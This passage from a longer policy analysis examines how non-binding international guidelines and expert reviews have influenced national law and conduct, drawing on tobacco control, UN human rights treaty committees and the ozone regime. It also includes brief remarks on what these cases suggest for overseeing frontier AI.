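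Plain packaging is a clear example of a non-binding guideline hardening into national law. Under plain packaging, every brand comes in the same drab pack with its name in a standard typeface. No country required this in 2008, when the guidelines suggested it. Australia passed the first such law in 2011, and one of the law's stated aims was to give effect to the country's obligations under the convention. More than twenty countries have since followed.

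The parties have also negotiated one protocol, on illicit trade, adopted in 2012 and in force since 2018. Its members must license manufacturers and set up a system to track packs from the factory onwards. They may not delegate these duties to the tobacco industry, so an idea from the guidelines on industry influence became binding in this one field. Only about seventy states have joined the protocol.

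### Two studies of whether smoking fell faster

Smoking was already declining in many countries before 2003, so estimating the treaty's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Two teams of researchers used the same basic method, interrupted time series analysis, and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers using this method fit a trend to the years before an event, extend it past the event, and test whether the actual figures depart from it.

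*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) gathers national figures on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 percent of world consumption. It tests whether the yearly decline in cigarettes per adult sped up after 2003 and finds no significant change.

They then used a second method, estimating from data before 2003 how consumption varied with a country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, and using the result to forecast later years. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 cigarettes a year more than forecast. This was well within the margin of error, because only a gap above 364 would have fallen outside the 95 percent range. With a range this wide, the study could have missed a moderate global benefit.

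The global figure also combines opposite results. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were each smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, counted smokers rather than cigarettes. They studied people aged 10 to 24, the ages at which most smokers start, in 170 countries, and compared the ten years after each country ratified the convention with the trend of the ten years before. They treated China separately because state-owned companies supply most of its market. Ten years after ratification, the share of young people who smoked was 7.5 percent lower than the earlier trend implied, and there were 24 million fewer young smokers (confidence interval 0.4 million to 47.6 million).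 They also estimated that 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had quit.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per person aged 15 and over | Smokers under 25, and quitting at 45 to 59 |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Start date | 2003, with checks on 1999 and on each ratification | Each country's ratification |
| Counterfactual | Long trend since 1970, plus a forecast from national characteristics | Straight or curved trend over the previous ten years |
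| World result | No significant change | 7.5 percent lower youth smoking rate |
| High-income countries | Consumption fell below the forecast | Youth smoking rate 11.5 percent above the trend |
| Poorer countries | Consumption rose above the forecast | Youth smoking rate 36.8 percent below the trend in the low-income group |

Paraje and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the start date. Only five countries ratified in 2003, so a test for a break in that year might miss effects that came later. But Hoffman and colleagues had also run one analysis with the data aligned to each country's ratification and another without China. They found no effect in either, so neither change alone can explain the disagreement.

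The difference in outcomes probably explains more. Young people smoke a small part of the world's cigarettes, so a decade of fewer young people taking up smoking might have little effect on total consumption. Existing smokers in countries with rising incomes can also afford more cigarettes, so both findings could be true.

The two studies also use different data. Hoffman and colleagues built their own dataset because the standard international estimates fill gaps with statistical smoothing, which can remove the sudden breaks this method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues used smoothed estimates, but they acknowledge the problem and report similar results for the 65 countries with the most surveys.

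The shape of the paper's trends is a greater worry. The paper uses the curve that best fitted the years before ratification, and for some groups this was a cubic, which can bend sharply when extended. In low-income countries, the youth smoking rate barely moved before ratification, from 8.7 to 8.6 percent, and then fell to 8.2 percent. For that to be 36.8 percent below trend, the trend would have had to rise to around 13 percent, which is hard to believe after years of near-stability. The global result is less fragile. The rate fell from 13.3 to 12.5 percent before ratification and to 11.2 percent after it, whereas a straight line would have reached about 11.7. On this rough calculation the decline still accelerated, but the final rate was closer to 4 percent below trend than to 7.5.

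Hoffman and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that the treaty produced a large, rapid drop in the world's cigarette consumption. Paraje and colleagues give reasonable evidence that fewer young people smoked after ratification than the earlier trend suggested. Neither study can show that ratification was the cause, because both compare countries with projections of their own earlier trends. Some governments may have ratified because they had already decided to act against smoking, which could explain part of the change. Almost every country has joined, so researchers have few non-members to use for comparison.

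### What changed in national law

The evidence on legislation is stronger. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz (2016), in *Accelerated Adoption of Smoke-Free Laws After Ratification*, compared countries that had ratified the convention with those that had not, allowing for income and years since ratification. Ratification significantly raised the probability that a country would ban smoking in indoor workplaces, restaurants and bars. The effect then faded, with a half-life of 3.1 years for workplaces and 3.8 years for restaurants and bars. At that rate, about a tenth of the initial effect on workplace laws remains after ten years.

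The fading has at least two possible explanations. The five-year deadline in the guidelines may have pushed governments to act early and lost its force once it had passed. Or the governments most ready to legislate may have planned ratification and their new laws together, which would be a selection effect. Advertising bans followed a similar course. Countries adopted complete bans faster after ratification, but progress slowed after 2007, according to a summary from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2016).

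Hiilamo and Glantz tried to separate the treaty's effect from what countries had already done. For most measures, they took their baseline from the tobacco industry's records of smoking and advertising rules around the world in 1997. No country then required picture warnings or banned smoking in pubs. By 2019, 58 percent of countries had picture warnings covering at least half of the pack's main faces, and 40 percent had banned smoking in pubs. After allowing for a country's earlier rules, income and state capacity, the odds of having such warnings were 17 percent higher for each additional year since ratification, and the odds of having such a smoking ban were 13 percent higher.

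Taxes did not follow this pattern. The share of countries where tax made up at least 75 percent of the price of cigarettes rose only from 13 to 20 percent, and countries that had ratified earlier were, if anything, slightly less likely to be among them. The convention's wording may be part of the reason. Article 11 gives governments a minimum size for health warnings and a deadline for adopting them, while neither Article 6 nor its guidelines set a tax rate. Finance ministries also control taxes, and Hiilamo and Glantz describe how the industry lobbies these ministries because officials there know little about the convention.

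This gap is serious because large tax increases probably reduce smoking more than any other measure. In the study by Paraje and colleagues, youth smoking rates fell 21.8 percent below trend in the 23 countries that raised the tax share by at least ten percentage points, compared with 7.1 percent elsewhere. The convention appears to have spread warnings and smoking bans much more successfully than it spread large tax increases.

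*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) compares tobacco-control laws with smoking rates in 126 countries. It counts how many of five measures each country introduced at the highest level between 2007 and 2014: high taxes, full smoking bans, large picture warnings, complete advertising bans and support for quitting. Each additional measure was associated with a fall in the smoking rate of 1.57 percentage points between 2005 and 2015, or 0.94 points after adjustment for region, income and treaty membership. This association is substantial, given that average prevalence across all the countries fell by 2.55 points.

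Membership made no significant difference to smoking once the measures were taken into account. Strong laws were associated with less smoking in both member and non-member countries. Members were more likely to pass strong laws, but the sample had only ten non-members, and Gravely and colleagues accept that weak support for tobacco control may have kept those countries from joining. Even among members, strong laws were uncommon. By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had none of the five measures at the highest level, and only one had all five.

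### Guidelines as evidence before tribunals

The guidelines had their clearest legal effect when companies and other states challenged the laws based on them. In 2009, Uruguay required warnings on 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. It had also limited each brand to a single version, which stopped companies from selling "light" or "gold" varieties that smokers might think safer. Philip Morris took Uruguay to arbitration under its investment treaty with Switzerland, arguing that the rules had destroyed the value of the company's brands and treated it unfairly.

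The tribunal rejected every claim in July 2016 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. The company had complained that Uruguay adopted the rules without proper study. The tribunal answered that a country with limited resources did not have to repeat the research, because the convention and its guidelines already supplied the evidence. This saved Uruguay most of the expense of proving its case. The tribunal relied on the guidelines even though Switzerland, whose treaty the company had invoked, had signed the tobacco convention but never ratified it.

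One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented in part. He accepted the large warnings but considered the rule allowing only one version of each brand arbitrary, and pointed out that neither the convention nor the guidelines called for it. The majority upheld that rule too, so a government could win without support from the guidelines. Tribunals often defer to governments on public health, and Uruguay might have won without the convention.

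The dispute over Australia's plain packaging law tested the guidelines more precisely. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably interfered with trademarks. Only Honduras belonged to the tobacco convention. Australia argued that the guidelines amounted to an international standard. WTO rules presume that a regulation based on such a standard creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, so the complainants would then have had to rebut that presumption.

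In 2018 the WTO panel refused to treat the guidelines' passages on plain packaging as a standard of this kind, but it still ruled for Australia after examining extensive evidence on whether the law could reduce smoking. On trademarks, it noted that Australia had acted in line with emerging international health policy reflected in the guidelines. Honduras argued on appeal that the panel had given non-binding texts too much weight. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2020, because the panel had used the guidelines only as additional factual support for a conclusion it had already reached.

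Guidelines can therefore help a state that wants to act without obliging any other state to act. This matters because companies sue partly to cause delay. New Zealand introduced a plain packaging bill in 2014 but held it back while the Australian cases continued, and passed it only in 2016. Governments have won the vast majority of such legal challenges, according to a legal review summarized in WHO FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), the expert group's report to the 2025 conference. The review advises governments to document their reasons in advance and to cite international recommendations, which can spare them new local studies.

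### How the industry responded

Tobacco companies use other tactics besides litigation. Hiilamo and Glantz describe companies paying for research on tobacco's economic benefits, financing restaurant and bar associations that oppose smoking bans, and warning that higher taxes increase smuggling. When taxes go up, companies may also raise the price of premium brands by more than the tax and absorb part of the tax on the cheapest brands, which protects profits and keeps poorer smokers buying.

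Companies have also promoted weaker rules as an alternative to strict ones. Spain's 2006 law banned smoking in workplaces but let owners of bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square metres decide whether to allow it. *The so-called "Spanish model"*, a case study of that law, finds that it resembled programmes Philip Morris had promoted, and that several European and Latin American countries later passed similar laws. *First quantitative evidence that the FCTC sped enactment of tobacco control laws* (Glantz, 2013) reports that ratifying the convention sped up laws on warning labels, while voluntary agreements with the industry slowed them down.

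Hoffman and colleagues suggest that strict laws in rich countries may have led companies to move their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones. If so, the convention may have reduced smoking in some places at the expense of others. This would explain the split in their results, but they did not test it, and they mention other explanations: rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and countries joining the European Union had to adopt its tobacco rules. Paraje and colleagues also found falls in youth smoking outside the rich world, which fits poorly with large-scale displacement, although a company could sell more to adults while recruiting fewer teenagers.

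The industry has also tried to influence the conference itself. In 2017 Reuters reported, based on internal documents from Philip Morris International, that the company ran a campaign to lobby delegates and to bring more officials from trade, finance and agriculture ministries into delegations that health ministries would otherwise dominate. The company defended its contacts with governments as a normal part of business. A rule against industry employees on delegations does little to prevent such influence, since a trade ministry official can make the industry's case without working for it.

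The problem is harder where the state owns the tobacco industry. In China, the same organization regulates tobacco and runs the national monopoly, and its officials have served on the country's delegation to the convention. Paraje and colleagues found that the smoking rate among young people in China rose from 10.7 to 13.1 percent in the ten years after ratification.

### The 2025 conference

The eleventh conference, COP11, met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. Its main attempt to strengthen tobacco control concerned measures beyond those the convention requires, which Article 2.1 encourages governments to adopt. The expert group had described sixteen such measures, including a ban on cigarette filters, a cap on nicotine content, a quota on manufacture and imports that shrinks every year, and a ban on sales to anyone born after a certain date. The group recommended that governments consider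 these measures "with a view to their potential adoption" and report on any they introduced.

The conference's bureau put similar language into a draft decision. According to the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Summary Policy Recommendations for COP11 Agenda Items* (2025), the draft invited parties to consider adopting the measures and to report on the results. In the WHO FCTC decision of 22 November 2025, the conference only invites parties "to note" the measures, which it calls voluntary and presents as options. The final text drops the request to report, though the secretariat will publish any information governments submit under their existing duties.

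ASH, an American anti-smoking group, read the result more generously. Its *COP11 Synopsis* (2025) said the decision invited parties to note the report and consider the measures. The exact wording could matter in court, where the expert group hoped its work would help governments defend new laws, as the earlier guidelines had. A tribunal will probably give less weight to a list that the conference only noted than to guidelines that it adopted.

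Governments could not agree on two other items. One was how to regulate what cigarettes contain and what companies must disclose about it, on which the conference has had only partial guidelines since 2010. The other was nicotine addiction and the industry's "harm reduction" argument that newer products such as vapes are a safer choice for smokers. Both were still open on the second-to-last day, according to WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 5* (2025). The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *COP11 Marks Critical Progress in Global Tobacco Control* (2025) confirms that the conference ended without a decision on either. Governments did adopt decisions on funding, environmental harm and the industry's legal liability. The following week, members of the illicit trade protocol agreed on further measures on licensing and the supply of key inputs.

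The convention requires its members to file regular reports but has never had a general, formal procedure for examining them. In 2016 an expert group proposed a committee of up to fifteen independent specialists that would review about half of the reports between conferences and make non-binding recommendations. Many governments objected, and in 2018 the conference settled on voluntary reviews. Twenty-five countries volunteered for a pilot, and outside experts assessed twelve of them.

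The permanent version relied on volunteer countries to review one another. Each had to supply an expert and gather its own documents, with no visit and no money from the secretariat, and the findings would stay within the group. WHO FCTC's *Voluntary Implementation Peer Review and Support Mechanism* (2025) reports that four countries replied when the secretariat called for volunteers in September 2024. One had confused the scheme with a different programme, and two withdrew after learning more, partly because they were neighbours who already discussed these matters with each other. Only one country remained, which was too few for a peer review.

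The secretariat suggested that the conference either make peer reviews compulsory for all members or end the scheme. None of the fourteen decisions in WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025), the official list from COP11, has peer review in its title.

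## Human rights: expert committees and state reporting

The tobacco convention's members never set up a lasting procedure for examining one another's reports. The UN human rights treaties have had one since 1970, when Niger sent the first report to the committee on racial discrimination. Human rights are a hard test for non-binding bodies. Unlike high tariffs, torture mostly hurts people inside a state's own borders, so other governments seldom retaliate. If outside questioning improves a state's conduct, it probably does so through domestic politics.

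### Experts and peers

Nine core treaties cover subjects such as torture, racial discrimination and the rights of women and children. The parties to each treaty elect a committee of ten to twenty-three experts for four-year terms. The members are unpaid, and many have other jobs. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) cites a finding that by 2000 almost half of those elected had been government employees.

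In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), governments examine one another. The UN created it in 2006 together with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. According to New Security Beat, a policy blog, three full rounds have taken place since 2008, and any UN member may make recommendations to the state under review.

| | Treaty committees | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A treaty that the state has ratified | A UN resolution |
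| Examiners | Independent experts | Other governments |
| States covered | Parties to the treaty | All UN members |
| Interval | Two to five years on paper | About four and a half years |
| Result | "Concluding observations" with recommendations | Recommendations that the state either accepts or merely "notes" |

The two systems overlap, because the documents for each periodic review include a summary of what the treaty committees have found.

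For their first two decades, the committees could not pass judgment on individual states. In 1980 most members of the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant on civil and political rights, wanted to comment on each state's report. In the East German view, this would interfere in states' internal affairs, and a bloc of members coordinated by the Soviet Union prevented it until the end of the Cold War. All the committees now publish concluding observations, which most lawyers regard as non-binding. The committees gained this power without any amendment to the treaties, so a committee's role can grow even if its founding text is weak.

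### One report's path through the system

A party to the Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. The committee often sends questions in advance, and the state's answers can count as its report. Campaigners may send "shadow reports" that correct or supplement the government's account. A government delegation then travels to Geneva for two or three meetings of three hours each. The committee later publishes its concluding observations and asks the state to reply in writing to a few urgent recommendations within a year and to address the rest in its next report.

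*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) describes Chile's review in May 2009 and the events around it. A month before the review, Chilean groups told the committee that the country's legal definition of torture did not match the treaty's. Two days after the review, the newspaper La Tercera reported an exchange between the government and an international human rights federation over Chile's compliance. The committee put the definition at the top of its recommendations. By September, President Michelle Bachelet had sent a bill to Congress, citing the committee's recommendations as one reason.

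That bill never left the lower house. In 2014 ten left-wing deputies introduced another, again citing the committee, and colleagues amended some of its articles to fit the recommendations. In 2016 it stalled in the Senate over an article that ruled out amnesties, pardons and statutes of limitations for torture. Senators from the left and right objected that the article contradicted the penal code. Congress dropped it, and the rest of the bill became law that November, seven and a half years after the review.

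This is unusually clear evidence of hardening, since the sponsors of both bills said where the idea came from. But the process can be selective. Chile's politicians adopted the recommendation that enough of them supported, but when Creamer and Simmons wrote, Congress had still not repealed the amnesty laws or lifted the time limit on prosecuting torture, both of which the committee had criticized.

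### Does joining a treaty improve conduct?

A few well-documented cases cannot show what the treaties do on average. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined 166 countries over almost forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After allowing for differences between countries, she found that ratification was seldom associated with better conduct than otherwise expected, and quite often with worse. Her explanation was that governments get credit for good intentions when they ratify a treaty, which can reduce the pressure on them to change.

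Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments often ratified treaties for appearances, and some became more repressive afterwards, but countries with stronger links to international non-governmental organizations tended to treat their people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that the treaties helped indirectly, by giving campaigners a cause that governments could not openly reject.

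In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons asked where this indirect effect should be strongest. She tried to correct for the selection effect by modelling why states ratify, and found that treaties helped most in partly or newly democratic countries. People in stable democracies already had most of the protections, and demanding them was too risky in stable autocracies. Citizens of countries in between had a reason to use a treaty and some means of doing so, such as courts that could rule against the government.

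The early studies may also have relied on misleading data. Researchers usually score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that these monitors have come to look harder for abuse, in more places, and to count more acts as abuse. Suppose the police in one country beat 100 prisoners in 1980 and 100 in 2005, but monitors hear of 10 cases in the first year and 60 in the second. The country's score gets worse although its conduct has not changed.

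Fariss built a statistical model that lets the standard behind such scores shift over time but treats records of mass killings as consistent. With this correction, respect for human rights rises, and ratification of the torture convention is associated with better conduct instead of worse. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the model in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced the data on lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers and still got the same upward trend. When they relaxed the model's assumptions, the improvement disappeared. If they are right, Fariss's scores track the decline of mass killing much better than changes in torture and other lesser abuses.

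### How Creamer and Simmons scored the reports

All these studies are about what happens after a state joins a treaty. Creamer and Simmons studied what happens after a state goes through the reporting procedure, which is closer to what a non-binding body does.

In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) scored every report that states had sent to the Committee against Torture. A government earned a high score by admitting its shortcomings and responding to the committee's earlier criticism. The score does not measure the accuracy of the report.

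For the women's rights convention, the two researchers scored reports on four points, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania. Three made up a quality index: how openly the government acknowledged gaps in its laws and policies, how openly it acknowledged breaches, and whether it gave separate data for women and men. The fourth was how well the government answered the committee's previous observations. The researchers read 621 reports from 1982 to 2014.

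States were more likely to report on torture if their neighbours did, and if they had a national human rights institution, a public body that monitors rights at home. New democracies reported less often than other states, but their reports tended to be exceptionally frank. Autocracies also filed reports, but many of these were whitewash. Creamer and Simmons suggest that new democracies wait until they are ready for the political consequences of an honest report, because their citizens are likely to read it.

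### The effect of repeated reviews

The 2019 torture study estimates the effect on conduct using the number of reviews, not the quality scores. Creamer and Simmons argue that even an evasive report gives the committee and campaigners a chance to supply better information. Their data cover 154 parties to the convention between 1988 and 2014, 53 of which had completed at least three reviews. They measured conduct with Fariss's scores, two years after each review.

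An ordinary regression would struggle to isolate the effect of a review, because democratic reform can make a government more willing to face one and an earlier review can encourage democratic reform. Researchers who control for democracy may remove part of the review's effect, while those who don't may attribute the effects of reform to the review.

Creamer and Simmons therefore first estimated how likely each country was to undergo review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, past scores and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to cases whose outcome had been unlikely. In the simplest version of this method, a country that went through review counts as five cases if its chance of review was 20 percent, and as 1.25 if its chance was 80 percent. After the weighting, countries with and without a review should resemble each other in everything the researchers measured,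 which makes it fairer to compare their later scores.

One additional review was associated with a score 0.235 points higher two years later. The scale has no natural unit, but for comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 in the year President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution of 2004. The effect of a single review, considered apart from the country's history of reviews, was smaller (0.150) and barely distinguishable from zero. Creamer and Simmons conclude that the benefit builds over repeated reviews, as the recommendations become more specific and a government finds it harder to go back on what it said last time.

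One objection is that governments that report may already want to improve. Against this, states that never reported began with better average scores than the others, but states that reported at least moderately often later overtook them. Still, a new democracy that delays its report until it is ready may well be carrying out reforms at the same time, and researchers cannot observe political will directly.

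Creamer and Simmons also calculated that a hidden difference of about 0.1 points between the two groups would be enough to make their result lose significance at the 5 percent level. That is roughly two fifths of the estimated effect and well below Ukraine's gain in one year, so a hidden difference of that size is easy to imagine. The criticism of Fariss's scores applies here too, because a scale that mainly reflects mass killing is poorly suited to detecting a decline in torture.

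*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) applied the same approach in another field and similarly found that reporting had a significant positive effect on women's rights. The similar results are less likely to be a coincidence because the two treaties have different subjects and different campaigners. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that repeated review has a modest benefit, though its exact size is uncertain.

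### Campaigners, newspapers and legislatures

Creamer and Simmons think most of this benefit comes through people in the country under review. A review gives campaigners a date to prepare for, journalists an event to cover and legislators a list of proposals from nonpartisan experts. To test this, they looked for traces of the reviews in three places.

The Committee against Torture typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report it reviewed between 2007 and 2014. In all but two of those years, local groups submitted more of them than international groups did. Under the women's convention, local groups submitted about a third of the 1,026 shadow reports on 182 state reports. Countries with more torture generally drew more shadow reports, but local groups were reluctant to write them where governments tortured systematically.

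Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest newspapers in each of fifteen Latin American countries for articles about the torture convention. Coverage peaked in the year of a review and remained somewhat higher than usual the year after. Venezuelan newspapers almost never mentioned the committee until the country's 2014 review, which prompted 25 articles. But the totals are small. Colombia's El Tiempo, which they describe as prolific, published eighteen articles on the convention in about twenty years. Coverage on that scale can inform campaigners and politicians, but it is unlikely to have changed public opinion.

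The legislative records are more persuasive. In 2004 the committee told Argentina to set up a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Little happened until 2012, when experts from a related UN subcommittee visited and a senator urged colleagues to act fast because the experts would return. That November, Congress passed the law creating the body. In Mexico, legislators cited the committee's 2012 recommendations in debates that led to a new torture law in 2017.

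Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the committee caused these laws. They chose Latin America because it has elections, active campaigners and a fairly free press, so their examples show how the process can work in favourable conditions. New laws may also fail to change conduct. Mexican legislators referred to the women's convention more often than others in the region, yet discrimination and violence against women persisted through the first twenty years after ratification.

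Courts can do more than legislators for an individual victim, if national law allows it. Several committees hear complaints from individuals, but their findings in these cases are not binding either. In 2014 the women's rights committee found that Spain had failed Ángela González Carreño, whose former partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit. Spain's government paid no compensation until 2018, when its Supreme Court ordered it to pay €600,000, ruling that the state had to give effect to the committee's finding. In 2002, however, Ireland's Supreme Court refused to overturn the conviction of a man whose trial the Human Rights Committee had faulted, because the committee's views had no force in Irish law.

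### Criticism from friends and rivals

In the Universal Periodic Review, the critics are governments with their own interests. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that states go easier on their strategic partners when making recommendations. But the state under review accepts a partner's criticism more often than a substantially identical one from a country with weaker ties.

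Terman and Joshua Byun's *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022) found that states tend to raise sensitive matters, such as political repression, with their rivals, and safer subjects, such as the protection of women and children, with their friends. A government can thus collect many recommendations from its allies and accept most of them without addressing the abuses that keep it in power.

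Acceptance is a weak measure of influence. By 2021 states had made 64,164 recommendations, an average of more than 300 per UN member, and a government can easily accept one that asks it to "continue efforts" in some direction. Terman and Voeten's finding concerns what governments agree to in Geneva and is not evidence that they later do it.

### Late reports and cancelled sessions

The committees had too little time for their work long before the current funding crisis. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never filed a first report, and another 37 were overdue with a subsequent one. Somalia's first report was 26 years late.

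The committee could not have kept up if every state had filed on time. It reviews about six countries per session and normally holds three sessions a year. At that pace, reviewing all 162 states would take about nine years, but their reports are due every four years under the convention. The committee has given some states later deadlines, partly to limit its own workload. Late reports are therefore a poor measure of defiance, since they have also kept the committee from being overwhelmed.

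The crisis of 2025 and 2026 has made the gap much wider. ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a running record kept by a Geneva campaign group, the International Service for Human Rights, lists the effects:

| Date | Effect on the treaty committees |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Meeting time cut by 30 percent, and 39 state reviews delayed |
| 2025 | First cancellation of a torture committee session for lack of cash, with six country reviews postponed |
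| 2025 | No decision on 185 individual complaints |
| January 2026 | 332 state reports awaiting review |
| 2026 | Sessions of five committees shortened, several by a week or more |

States filed an average of 129 reports a year up to 2017, so the backlog equals about two and a half years of reports. The delay is longest at the disability committee, where ISHR describes a wait of nearly five years. The women's rights committee also had to cancel its summer 2026 session, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN’s walls*. The campaign network adds that when a review is delayed, local groups have to cover more than four years of laws and policies in their shadow reports.

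Visits have also suffered. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* reports that a separate UN subcommittee, which inspects prisons and police stations in the 96 states that have accepted its visits, made only four visits in 2025. The Argentine law of 2012 followed such a visit. The Universal Periodic Review has continued, but the UN's deputy human rights chief warned in December 2025 that staffing in 2026 would drastically limit its secretariat's ability to hold reviews on schedule.

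The immediate cause is that the UN is short of cash because its members have not paid all their dues. The Citizen's *UN rights work faces existential threat amid funding crisis* cites an ISHR report that attributes the crisis to unpaid American contributions and to Chinese and Russian efforts to defund human rights bodies. The committees also face a longer-running shortfall. The General Assembly adopted a formula for their resources in 2014, but ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by campaign groups, argues that they receive less than the formula requires because of political pressure from some states.

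Governments can therefore weaken a committee without leaving its treaty or disputing any of its findings. The cuts also limit repeated reviews, the feature that Creamer and Simmons found most useful. If the benefit comes from that repetition, a committee that reviews each country every nine or ten years may retain little of it, even though it still meets and publishes.

Some governments do not attend their reviews. Israel missed its periodic review in January 2013 but attended a rescheduled one that October. The United States missed its review in November 2025. Nicaragua sent no delegation to the torture committee in 2022. A committee can proceed without the government, and the torture committee has begun to examine some states that never filed a first report. The committee then still has campaigners' evidence, but it loses the discussion with officials that the procedure is meant to produce.

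### Countries without free courts or a free press

The route through domestic politics depends on several conditions. Campaigners must be able to write to the committee in Geneva without being imprisoned. Newspapers must be free to report its findings, and opposition politicians need a parliament where they can quote them. Victims seeking compensation need a court willing to rule against the government. Creamer and Simmons accept that the process can fail at any of these points and that its benefits are much less likely in stable autocracies.

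Evidence on women's health partly fits this pattern. Among low-income countries, ratifying the women's rights convention improved health outcomes only in democracies. Ratification mostly had no effect in middle-income countries, so democracy alone does not guarantee a benefit.

The same limits would apply to reviews of frontier AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI already relies partly on reporting. The two countries that matter most are the United States and China. The United States has independent courts, a free press and many campaigners who could use a critical report, but it has shown that it may not attend a review. China attends its human rights reviews and files reports, but its journalists and judges cannot freely use the findings against the government.

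In China, a committee on AI would have to rely mainly on officials, who might learn from preparing a report or want the respect of foreign experts. Creamer and Simmons describe both effects as plausible ways for reporting to improve conduct, but have not tested either one separately.

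## Ozone and money laundering: advice backed by outside consequences

Human rights committees depend mainly on people inside a country to act on their findings. Under the ozone and money-laundering regimes, a government that ignored expert advice or a non-binding standard could also lose trade or banking business abroad. Within a few years, both regimes changed how companies behaved.

| | Ozone layer | Money laundering |
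|---|---|---|
| Source of advice | Expert panels under the Montreal Protocol | The Financial Action Task Force and evaluators from other governments |
| Legal force of the advice | None, until members write it into the protocol's limits | None |
| Cost to a state that stays out or falls short | Loss of trade in the chemicals with members | Slower, more expensive or lost links to foreign banks |
| Who imposes the cost | Member governments, through import and export bans | Private banks, which fear fines from their own regulators |
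| Help for poorer states | A fund that richer members pay for | Advice and training |

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies used to cool refrigerators, pressurize spray cans, make insulating foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

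In March 1985, governments adopted *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, a framework convention. Article 2 requires members to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but gives no figures or dates. Negotiators had also tried to agree on a protocol, but each side proposed a rule that would have required little change on its own side. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban spray cans, which most of them had already restricted. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its companies had plenty of spare capacity. The negotiators settled for technical workshops and further talks.

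Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. As signed, the *Montreal Protocol* required each member to limit its production and consumption of five CFCs to half their 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, but allowed some extra production to supply developing countries.

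### Engineers on the panels

Article 6 of the protocol requires members to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Some panels cover atmospheric science and the effects of ozone loss. Another covers technology, and many of its committee members came from industry, including engineers from companies that used CFCs, such as electronics and refrigeration firms. These engineers knew which uses their companies could give up and at what cost.

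Their knowledge mattered most for CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Many people in the industry thought it indispensable, and American military specifications favoured it. Engineers from electronics firms, some of whom served on the solvents committee, tested alternatives and shared the results, and the armed forces changed their specifications. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, stopped using the solvent by early 1992, partly by making boards that needed no cleaning. In 1989 the technology panel had concluded that countries could eliminate nearly all use of the five CFCs by 2000, twice the cut that governments had agreed two years earlier.

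*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), by the policy scholar Edward Parson, gives these technical assessments much of the credit for the regime's rapid tightening. The panels judged what was feasible and left the choice of targets to governments. Companies had reason to take part because their engineers learned early what competitors were doing and which rules might follow.

The tobacco guidelines do the opposite and keep industry away from policy. A telephone manufacturer can stay in business without CFCs, but a cigarette company needs people to smoke. The engineers who know most about frontier AI work mainly for the companies that would face limits, so their position is closer to that of CFC producers than CFC users.

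### Tightening without new ratification

Adding a chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered requires only an adjustment, which is a decision by the members' meeting. Members must first seek consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those voting can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. In the text UNEP publishes, the London Amendment of 1990 replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members.

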